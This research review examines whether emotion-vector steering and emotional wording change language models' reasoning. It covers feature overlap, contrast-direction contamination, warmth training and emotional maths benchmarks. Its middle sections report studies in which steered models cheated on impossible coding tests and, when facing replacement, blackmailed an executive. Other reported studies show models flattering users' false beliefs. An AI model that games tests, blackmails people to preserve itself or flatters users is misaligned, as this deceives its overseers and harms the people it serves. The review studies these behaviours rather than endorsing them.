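In *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, Gong, Lai and Song (2025) measured side effects between features with unrelated meanings in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They took the features from sparse autoencoders and measured the overlap between two features as the cosine between their directions. To find unrelated pairs, they compared short AI-written descriptions of the features. They then steered along one feature of a pair and measured how far the ten most likely next tokens moved towards words typical of the other.

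Side effects grew with the cosine, but most cosines were small, with 85.5% below 0.1 in one layer of Pythia-70M. The side effects were about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M, or ten times weaker once Gong and colleagues excluded target features that hardly responded even to their own direction. For each sentence, they used the steering strength with the largest effect, so the results show what overlap can do under a strong edit rather than how much it disturbs a model in normal use.

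Some of these overlapping features may be related in ways their descriptions don't show. Gong and colleagues had two AI models judge 459,229 pairs with dissimilar descriptions, cosines above 0.4 and counterparts in both language models. At least one judge found a plausible link in 27.7% of the pairs. In a second test, a judge compared strongly overlapping pairs with weakly overlapping ones whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the strongly overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

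These figures don't show what share of all overlaps is meaningful, because the selection excluded pairs with similar descriptions. Overlap that recurs in two separately trained models is also less likely to be an accident of how one model packed its features. Two features could overlap because their words appear in the same kinds of document, even if their meanings have little in common.

One pair of features resembles tone and content. Gong and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small along a feature for good or bad outcomes of events, with expressions of sadness as the target. For the prompt "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly", steering raised the probability of "grateful" by 5.1 percentage points and lowered that of "bad" by 4.7. Outcomes and sadness are clearly related, so the comparison of descriptions did not exclude all overlap in meaning.

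Another test, by Gong and colleagues, used ordinary words instead of steering. They placed words linked to overlapping features before a sentence and checked whether words for emotions entered the 30 most likely next tokens. This happened in 26% of trials in Pythia-70M, compared with 21% after random words. They found no significant difference in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, for which they reused the overlaps found in the small models. The test covered only emotional vocabulary, which is one part of tone.

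### Side effects that follow meaning

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied overlap that is clearly meaningful. They used word vectors that no layer had yet processed, from Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and excited–calm, they averaged the vector differences within ten pairs of antonyms to get a direction.

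In the 12-billion-parameter model, the directions for many pairs of scales had cosines below 0.05, but many other pairs had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Pairs with higher cosines also tended to go together more closely in a survey in which people rated 301 words on the same scales. The correlation between the two measures was 0.76.

To measure side effects, Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's starting vector along one scale by 35% of the vector's length, then restored its original length. They then asked the model which of two antonyms from another scale it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to call it kind. The side effect was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two scales. For the most closely aligned scales, it averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and was weaker but still substantial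 in the larger ones.

This side effect could come from any of three sources:

- The direction for beauty may contain some kindness, if the more beautiful word in an antonym pair is often also the kinder one.
- The model may read kindness along a direction that overlaps with beauty, without the correction that made the "happy" probe ignore "cat".
- Later layers may treat beauty as evidence of kindness, which would be functional coupling.

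All three predict larger side effects for scales that people associate with each other, and those scales also have larger cosines. The experiment therefore can't distinguish among the three.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening the starting vectors, which earlier work had done to reduce side effects. This lowered the average correlation between the model's word associations and people's ratings by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap reflects real relations between meanings and is not just noise. However, people's ratings mix the scales too. Someone may rate a word as kind because they find it beautiful, so a model can match those ratings without isolating kindness. The scales kind–cruel and excited–calm are close to tone, but the experiment tested associations of single words, not the tone of a text.

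### Training a model for less overlap

Miller and colleagues tried to remove overlap between features through training. They inserted a sparse autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it. The autoencoder had 65,536 features, with 20 active per token. They trained it with a penalty on overlap between its feature directions, then fixed those directions and trained the rest of the model to work with them. All the training used maths problems.

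They swapped first names to test whether edits had become more isolated. Whenever the feature for "Mike" was active in a word problem, for example, they switched it off and switched on the feature for another name. With 12 names and 30 problems, this gave 3,960 cases. Under the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The share of correct answers was about the same. The new name also appeared more often in a smaller Llama model as the penalty increased.

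An isolated edit should also leave the rest of the answer unchanged. The table shows how much of the original wording reappeared in the same order after the swap, and how much the set of active features changed (0 means no change).

| Penalty on overlap | Original wording kept | Change in features used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 0.222 |
| Weak | 74.6% | 0.254 |
| Medium | 73.0% | 0.235 |
| Strong | 77.3% | 0.214 |

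By these measures, the strong penalty helped only slightly, and the weaker ones made the edits less isolated. All three penalties preserved more of the original wording than no penalty did when Miller and colleagues swapped animals instead of names, but none did when they swapped places. Reducing overlap evidently makes it easier to insert a new feature, but the evidence that it protects everything else is mixed.

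The training did not lower the model's accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems, but under the strongest penalty the model used only about two thirds as many features. Some of the gain in isolation may therefore come from storing fewer features. Miller and colleagues measured performance only on maths, which needs little emotional range, so a loss of features for tone could have gone unnoticed. They also point out that the name in a word problem does not affect the correct answer, whereas tone may affect a conclusion.

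### When the data contaminate the direction

Editing along the wrong direction can cause side effects even when the features themselves don't overlap. The usual choice of direction is the difference between the average activation vectors of two groups of texts, which includes every feature that is more common in one group than in the other.

Suppose the directions for joy and good news are at right angles, and good news occurs in 90% of the joyful texts and 10% of the calm ones. Subtracting the average activation for the calm texts from the average for the joyful ones then gives the joy direction plus 0.8 times the good-news direction. This combined direction is 39° away from joy, and steering along it adds 0.8 units of good news for every unit of joy. Using more texts of the same kind would reduce the error from chance differences between the groups, but would not remove the good-news component.

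Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict from the contrast data whether steering will work. They computed directions for six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For each direction, they measured how much the model's preference for the intended answer increased with the strength of steering. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the total variance within the groups. Its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.76.

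To learn what this ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activation vectors from known features, with up to a hundred times as many features as dimensions. They estimated one feature's direction from 400 pairs of vectors and compared it with the true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the two directions matched. Its correlation was −0.01 with the largest overlap allowed between features and −0.33 with the number of active features. A low ratio may therefore mean that the data gave a poor estimate of the direction, even if the model's features are no more crowded than usual.

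Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that features occurring together in the data can contaminate a direction. Their artificial data didn't test this, because the other features were unrelated to the contrast between the groups and could contaminate the direction only by chance.

The signal-to-noise ratio also wouldn't reveal the other kind of contamination. If good news were equally common in joyful and calm texts, it would add nothing to the difference between the averages. In the example above, it increases the squared length of that difference from 1 to 1.64. It also varies less within each group, because 90% of the texts in a group are now alike in whether they contain good news. Both changes raise the ratio, even though the direction is worse. None of the 38 datasets was about emotion, but the same calculation applies to any emotion vector based on averages.

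### Which remedy suits tone

None of these studies measured how much the features that represent a text's tone overlap with those that represent its subject. The overlap is probably mostly accidental for neutral content, such as the amount of a bill, and meaningful for content that people rarely describe without emotion, such as a funeral or a job offer. Many subjects fall in between. For example, people probably complain more about taxes than about cats.

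A corrected probe vector is enough to deal with accidental overlap because, like the "happy" probe, it is at right angles to the directions of the features it should ignore. Correcting for a single overlapping feature with a cosine of 0.02 hardly changes the probe. Even at 0.3, the corrected probe needs to be only 5% longer than an uncorrected one, so it amplifies noise very little. Correcting for a great many features at once amplifies noise more.

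Meaningful overlap doesn't make the geometry harder, but it makes the right probe harder to find. A probe trained on ordinary text will use good news as a sign of joy, because that usually improves its accuracy. Researchers need texts in which tone and content vary independently, such as joyful, calm and angry versions of the same job offer. In the earlier example, making good news equally common in both groups reduces the unwanted 0.8 to zero. The stories by Sofroniew and colleagues balance only the topics in this way.

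Balanced texts can't separate features that the network has merged. In the example with one dimension for tone and news, a joyful text about bad news and an angry text about good news both have the value 0. Balanced texts would reveal the problem, because every probe would perform at chance on these combinations, but only further training of the network could separate the features.

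## Whether changing tone changes reasoning

In the threshold example about an overdose, removing the tone changed the model's decision but left the content intact. Real models also reach different conclusions when researchers change the tone. The cause may be the same kind of functional coupling, but it may also be entanglement, distracting words, or an edit large enough to disrupt the model.

### Desperation and cheating

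Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. While it worked, the researchers steered it along the emotion vectors they had averaged from stories. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1, on a scale where 1 is the average length of the activation vectors. With the "calm" vector, the rate fell from about 65% when they suppressed it to about 10% when they strengthened it.

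In one task, the model had to add up lists of numbers faster than Python's built-in function. The test lists all happened to be evenly spaced, like 2, 4, 6, 8, so a short formula gives their sum. Without steering, the model used this shortcut in 30% of attempts. It did so in every attempt when the researchers added the "desperate" vector or subtracted the "calm" vector, each at a strength of 0.05, and in none when they steered the opposite way. In one attempt, its program checked only the first ten numbers before applying the formula, so it would give a wrong total for any list that broke the pattern after that.

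The transcript of that attempt, with the "desperate" vector added, contains no clear signs of emotion. When the researchers suppressed "calm" instead, the transcript contained "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", speculation about whether the model was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed.

In the first transcript, the reply read as neutral even though the researchers had strengthened the emotion vector inside the model, so a reply's tone need not reflect that vector. Because the model also cheated more often with the vector strengthened, the transcript suggests that the vector can affect decisions without first affecting the wording. The transcript had no panicky sentences early on that could have influenced the model's later steps.

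Suppose a simple model writes frantically when its desperation *d* exceeds 2, and cheats when *d* plus the pressure from failed tests exceeds 1. If the pressure is 0.5, raising *d* from 0 to 1 makes the model cheat in calm prose. A calm reply is therefore weak evidence that desperation played no part in the decision. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to conceal them while leaving the internal representations in place. However, they describe the missing signs of emotion in one transcript, which doesn't establish how often this happens.

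The cheating looks more like functional coupling than disruption. An edit that only disrupted the model should do similar damage whether the vector is added or subtracted, but the two had opposite effects. The edit also didn't seem to corrupt what the model knew about the task. In the neutral transcript, the steered model still recognised the built-in function as the best general solution, noticed which test failed, and used the correct formula. It differed mainly in how it responded to the failure.

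The least certain part is what the "desperate" vector contains. Desperate characters in stories probably often break rules or take drastic measures, whatever the topic. Averaging over topics would not remove this theme, just as it would not remove the good news in joyful stories. Steering with the vector may therefore make the model somewhat more likely to break rules, as well as adding desperation.

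### Blackmail and the limits of pleasantness

In another experiment, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant. It learned that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

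The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, and subtracting "nervous" increased it, so these effects don't simply depend on how pleasant the emotion is. With "nervous" subtracted, the model sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations, which shows that a less anxious tone can accompany a worse decision.

Anger increased blackmail only up to a strength of about 0.025. At higher strengths, the model sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to extreme anger disrupting the model's planning. The transcripts fit that account, but a large edit could also disrupt planning for reasons unrelated to anger.

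*Under Pressure* (2026) uses emotional wording in the prompt instead of steering. It tests small open models on a benchmark of impossible constraints and reports measurable shifts in their behaviour.

### Warmth and agreement

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or seek their approval at the expense of accuracy. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, while subtracting these vectors reduced it but made the replies harsher.

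In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely disagreed and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness and waiting. With the "loving" vector at +0.1, it suggested that the user might be painting with extraordinary intuition and encouraged them to treat the paintings as a gift. At −0.1, it disagreed more bluntly than it did without steering.

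The polite reply without steering shows that a considerate tone doesn't require agreement, so the way English expresses warmth doesn't explain the model's shift towards agreement. The shift could be due to functional coupling, but the "loving" vector may also contain approval, since loving characters in stories tend to support the people around them.

Other directions affect sycophancy even though they weren't built to. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) computed vectors for critical roles without using any examples of sycophancy. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a vector designed for the purpose. Vectors for conformist roles had weak and inconsistent effects rather than reliably increasing it, so critical and conformist roles are not opposite ends of a single scale that changes agreement equally well in both directions.

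### Training a model to be warm

Steering can push activation vectors into regions they rarely reach in normal use. Training avoids this problem, although it also changes the weights. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, on the rewritten replies.

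The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase in the main analysis was 7.43 points, although Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the increases as 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to about 11 when the user stated a false belief, but anger and happiness made no significant difference to it.

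Several checks rule out simpler explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so damage from training in general can't explain the result. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in error rate from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Prompting models to be warm, instead of training them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

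The warm models did about as well as the originals on school maths problems and on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. If warmth and content were inseparable in the models' representations, one would expect more widespread damage. Instead, errors increased when a correct answer was likely to disappoint the user, as one would expect if there were a trade-off between warmth and accuracy. However, the tests of general ability seldom create this conflict, so they may miss a dependence that matters in other situations.

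The training data also changed more than tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions for rewriting the replies. GPT-4o had to preserve all factual details, but also reassure users and validate their feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may also validate beliefs, even if every reply in its training data is accurate.

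Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two sources for this link. Models learn from human conversations, in which people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. People who rate replies during training may also prefer warmth to correctness. Like Sofroniew and colleagues, they suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement to weaken the link.

### When a style direction overlaps with truth

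Changing a model's style can also reduce its accuracy when researchers edit along a direction that overlaps with truthfulness. To study this problem in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) steered the chat model Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat towards Shakespeare's English and towards the style of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, then asked it questions that invite common misconceptions.

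For each attention head, a component that brings in information from other tokens, the study computed one direction from the average difference between stylised and ordinary replies and another from the average difference between true and false ones. These two directions overlapped more in heads sensitive to both style and truth than in other heads. Directions from different heads were nearly at right angles.

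Shen and colleagues corrected the overlap by finding the main directions of style variation within each shared head and removing them from the differences between true and false replies. They then steered along the style directions and the corrected truth directions together. In the Chinese test, 50% of answers were both truthful and informative with this correction, compared with 32% without it. A fixed linear correction recovered much of the lost accuracy, which supports the view that the features are separable but the usual steering directions mix them.

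The full method also adjusts the strength of steering at each token. When the researchers removed that adjustment but still corrected the overlap, only 20% of answers were truthful and informative. Some of the apparent conflict between style and truth therefore came from steering too strongly or in the wrong places.

The evidence has limits. Nearly all the truthfulness scores are multiples of 1/72, so the test probably had only 72 questions. The method also steers towards truth, so its success doesn't show that changing style alone would leave truthfulness unaffected. An archaic literary style also differs from an emotional tone, though both concern how something is said.

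### The same sums in an angry voice

Researchers can also change the tone of the question instead of changing the model. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) trained a model to rewrite maths and science problems in six emotional tones while preserving every number and relationship. They checked the rewrites with an automatic test, a second AI model and human reviewers, then tested eighteen models on the resulting 5,400 versions of 900 problems.

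Emotional wording lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of problem, although a few models lost less or improved. Dokme and colleagues then had their rewriting model turn the emotional versions back into neutral ones without seeing the originals. With the neutral versions, models solved about 70% of the problems they had got wrong because of the emotional wording. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems when the researchers did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

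| Models | Original | Emotional | Neutral again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve open models | 78.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Average of six frontier models | 96.5% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

These averages are a better guide than the 70%, which includes some luck, because a model that is inconsistent across wordings will get some of its failed problems right after any rewording. Neutral rewording restored 3.9 of the 5.1 points the open models had lost, 0.8 of the 2.3 points the frontier models had lost, and none of the 1.2 points GPT-5.4 had lost. Tone can explain most of the loss in the weaker models, but small changes of meaning introduced during rewriting may explain much of it in the strongest ones.

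Ordinary paraphrases of similar length and versions in archaic or bureaucratic language caused no systematic loss of accuracy. But versions with disgusting details and no emotion words lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. This suggests that vivid content can distract a model even when the text doesn't express an emotion. The comparison is imperfect, because a text full of disgusting details may convey disgust even without a word like "revolting".

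The mistakes also look like distraction. In one problem, Elvis drives at 18 miles per hour, west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, and the question is how far he ends up from home. A small Qwen model gave the correct answer, 54 miles, for the original and for two neutral versions. When a version described the trips as disgusting and nauseating, the model added the two distances instead of subtracting them and answered 234.

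Dokme and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify such mistakes by four of the smaller models. In 30% of the failures on emotional versions, emotional language seemed to have distracted the model from important details. The same pattern made up 4.5% of failures on the originals, 16.5% on the neutral rewordings and 13.8% on the paraphrases. Other kinds of mistake, such as misreading a condition or stopping too early, were about as common or more common in the neutral rewordings.

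Disgust lowered scores the most, by an average of 6.4 points, followed by fear at 5.2. Anger lowered them by 2.6 points and joy by only 1.9. Telling the models to ignore emotional language reduced the loss in two of the eight tested but increased it in five, so the distraction is not easy to remove by instruction.

None of this requires tone and content to be entangled. A linear probe on the last layer of four models could identify the emotional versions almost perfectly, even though these models did worse on them. The probe may have relied partly on phrases the rewriting model often used, but accuracy can clearly fall even when tone is easy to read from the model's activations. The results also don't show that the models used tone to choose an answer, because an irrelevant number or a vivid image can disrupt a calculation that doesn't need it.

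### Moderate and extreme steering

Steering leaves the question unchanged, so it adds no distracting words. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* presents E-STEER, which uses features from a sparse autoencoder to steer Qwen3-8B along the emotional scales of valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Each scale runs from −10 to 10.

On tests of logic, programming and maths, success was highest at moderate settings and fell towards both extremes. For example, setting arousal to +3 improved success by 4.7% compared with the neutral setting. The best settings also depended on the task, with lower dominance helping on easier tasks and higher dominance helping on harder ones.

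Psychologists have found similar curves in people, but disruption could also produce such a curve. Settings further from zero make larger edits, so both extremes should do damage even if the direction has nothing to do with emotion. A peak at +3 instead of 0 suggests that disruption isn't the full explanation. But choosing the best of several settings and comparing it with neutral tends to exaggerate the benefit.

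A control with randomly chosen features gives better evidence. On the logic test, replacing the emotional features with random ones reduced the variation in success across settings by 70.9%. For valence alone, the gap between the best and worst settings fell from 34.1% of the average success rate to 3.4%. Larger edits alone can't explain the difference, because the method scales its steering vectors to the length of the activation vector. The model is evidently more sensitive to the emotional features than to random ones, but this would also be true if the emotional features overlapped with others that the model needs for the task.

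Another confound is whether the model finishes its answer. With positive valence, it produced 33.1% more answers that fit within the length limit and that a program could read than with negative valence. A model that runs out of space or uses the wrong format fails the question even if its reasoning was sound. Longer or less orderly answers may therefore explain part of the effect on success.

Some errors occur even later, during word selection. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that models answered 89.6% of factual questions correctly under emotional steering, compared with 90.1% when prompted for the emotion instead. Accuracy under steering varied widely by emotion, with 100% for joy, 81% for sadness and 78% for disgust. One answer gave Alexander Graham Bell's name as "Alexander Bonniweeper". Steering towards sadness seems to have raised the scores of fragments such as "weep" in the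 middle of a name. The model may still have retrieved the right inventor, so this error is stronger evidence that steering interfered with wording than with factual recall.

### Fear and a choice of gambles

A decision can change without reasoning breaking down. A frightened person may prefer a safe option and still compare the options sensibly. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Sparks of Rationality* by offering the small model Qwen3-4B a choice between a certain sum of money and a gamble. They induced fear either through the prompt or by adding an emotion vector.

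Without the fear prompt or the fear vector, the model nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it). When the prompt described the model as afraid, it almost never gambled. The fear vector also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often when the expected gain was larger. Increasing the vector's strength gradually changed how the model valued larger sums.

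Tak and colleagues also checked whether the model's choices obeyed basic rules of consistency, such as preferring A to C if it preferred A to B and B to C. Emotional steering reduced consistency only modestly, though stronger steering reduced it more. At moderate strength, the fear vector seems to have changed the model's preferences more than its ability to follow them. Functional coupling predicts this result. An edit that scrambled the content should instead make the choices inconsistent or insensitive to the sums of money.

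A changed answer after an emotional prompt may show only that the model followed an instruction. For example, a model can calculate that a gamble is worthwhile and then refuse it because the user asked it to act afraid. Tak and colleagues call this "thinking about emotion" and contrast it with "emotional thinking", in which the model's written reasoning itself becomes fearful.

### A few dimensions for logic

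These experiments start with tone and look for effects on conclusions. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) instead starts with a conclusion and tests how much of the activation vector a model needs to reach it, using short logical arguments. In one argument, the premises are that if a desk is cool then it is pink, and that the desk is pink. The conclusion is that the desk is cool. The model has to answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't, so the correct answer here is 2.

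At a chosen layer, Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only the part of the activation vector **h** that lay along a few directions and replaced everything else with its average over neutral text. The edited vector is **μ** + **UU**ᵀ(**h** − **μ**), where **μ** is the average vector and the columns of **U** are the directions to keep. They trained **U** to keep the edited model's answers to logical arguments as close as possible to the original model's. Then they tried fewer and fewer directions.

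Keeping only two of the 4,096 dimensions in layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, or one of the 3,840 in layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, was enough for the models to judge 99% of new arguments correctly, on average. Removing those dimensions and keeping everything else reduced accuracy from 99% to 51%, about what guessing would give. The results were nearly the same for arguments in unfamiliar phrasings and for arguments with made-up words.

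Removing the logic dimensions had little effect on the models' factual knowledge, memory for word lists, or multiplication, and hardly changed their predictions of ordinary text. Keeping only the logic dimensions badly impaired these other abilities. In an 8-billion-parameter model full of overlapping features, researchers could remove one kind of conclusion with little damage to the rest. This counts against a strong version of the binding view, in which shared neurons make such selective removal impossible.

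The dimensions may encode whether an argument is valid rather than the reasoning that leads to that judgment. A single number is enough to record validity, and linear probes could first read it almost perfectly at around the same layers. In earlier layers, the models generally needed more dimensions. The dimensions do more than select the answer "1" or "2", because removing them did not affect performance on factual questions with the same two answers. But performance on problems that required several steps of deduction fell both when the researchers removed the dimensions and when they kept only them, so these dimensions don't account for reasoning in general.

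The control tasks did not include tone. Nobody knows whether removing the logic dimensions would change a model's tone, or whether steering towards anger would change the values along those dimensions. A random direction in Qwen's layer would have only about 2% of its length in a two-dimensional subspace, so accidental overlap should be small, but overlap that isn't due to chance could be larger.

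Keeping only the logic dimensions gives some indirect evidence. The edit replaced the rest of each activation vector, including any tone outside those dimensions, with an average. The models still judged the arguments correctly, so from that layer on, correct answers evidently didn't require that tone. But the arguments were unemotional statements about things like desks and trains, and both models answered without writing out their reasoning. With an angry or frightening argument, tone could change the verdict in an earlier layer, and the logic dimensions would then carry the changed verdict forward. In a model that reasons at length, the wording of one step could also affect the next.
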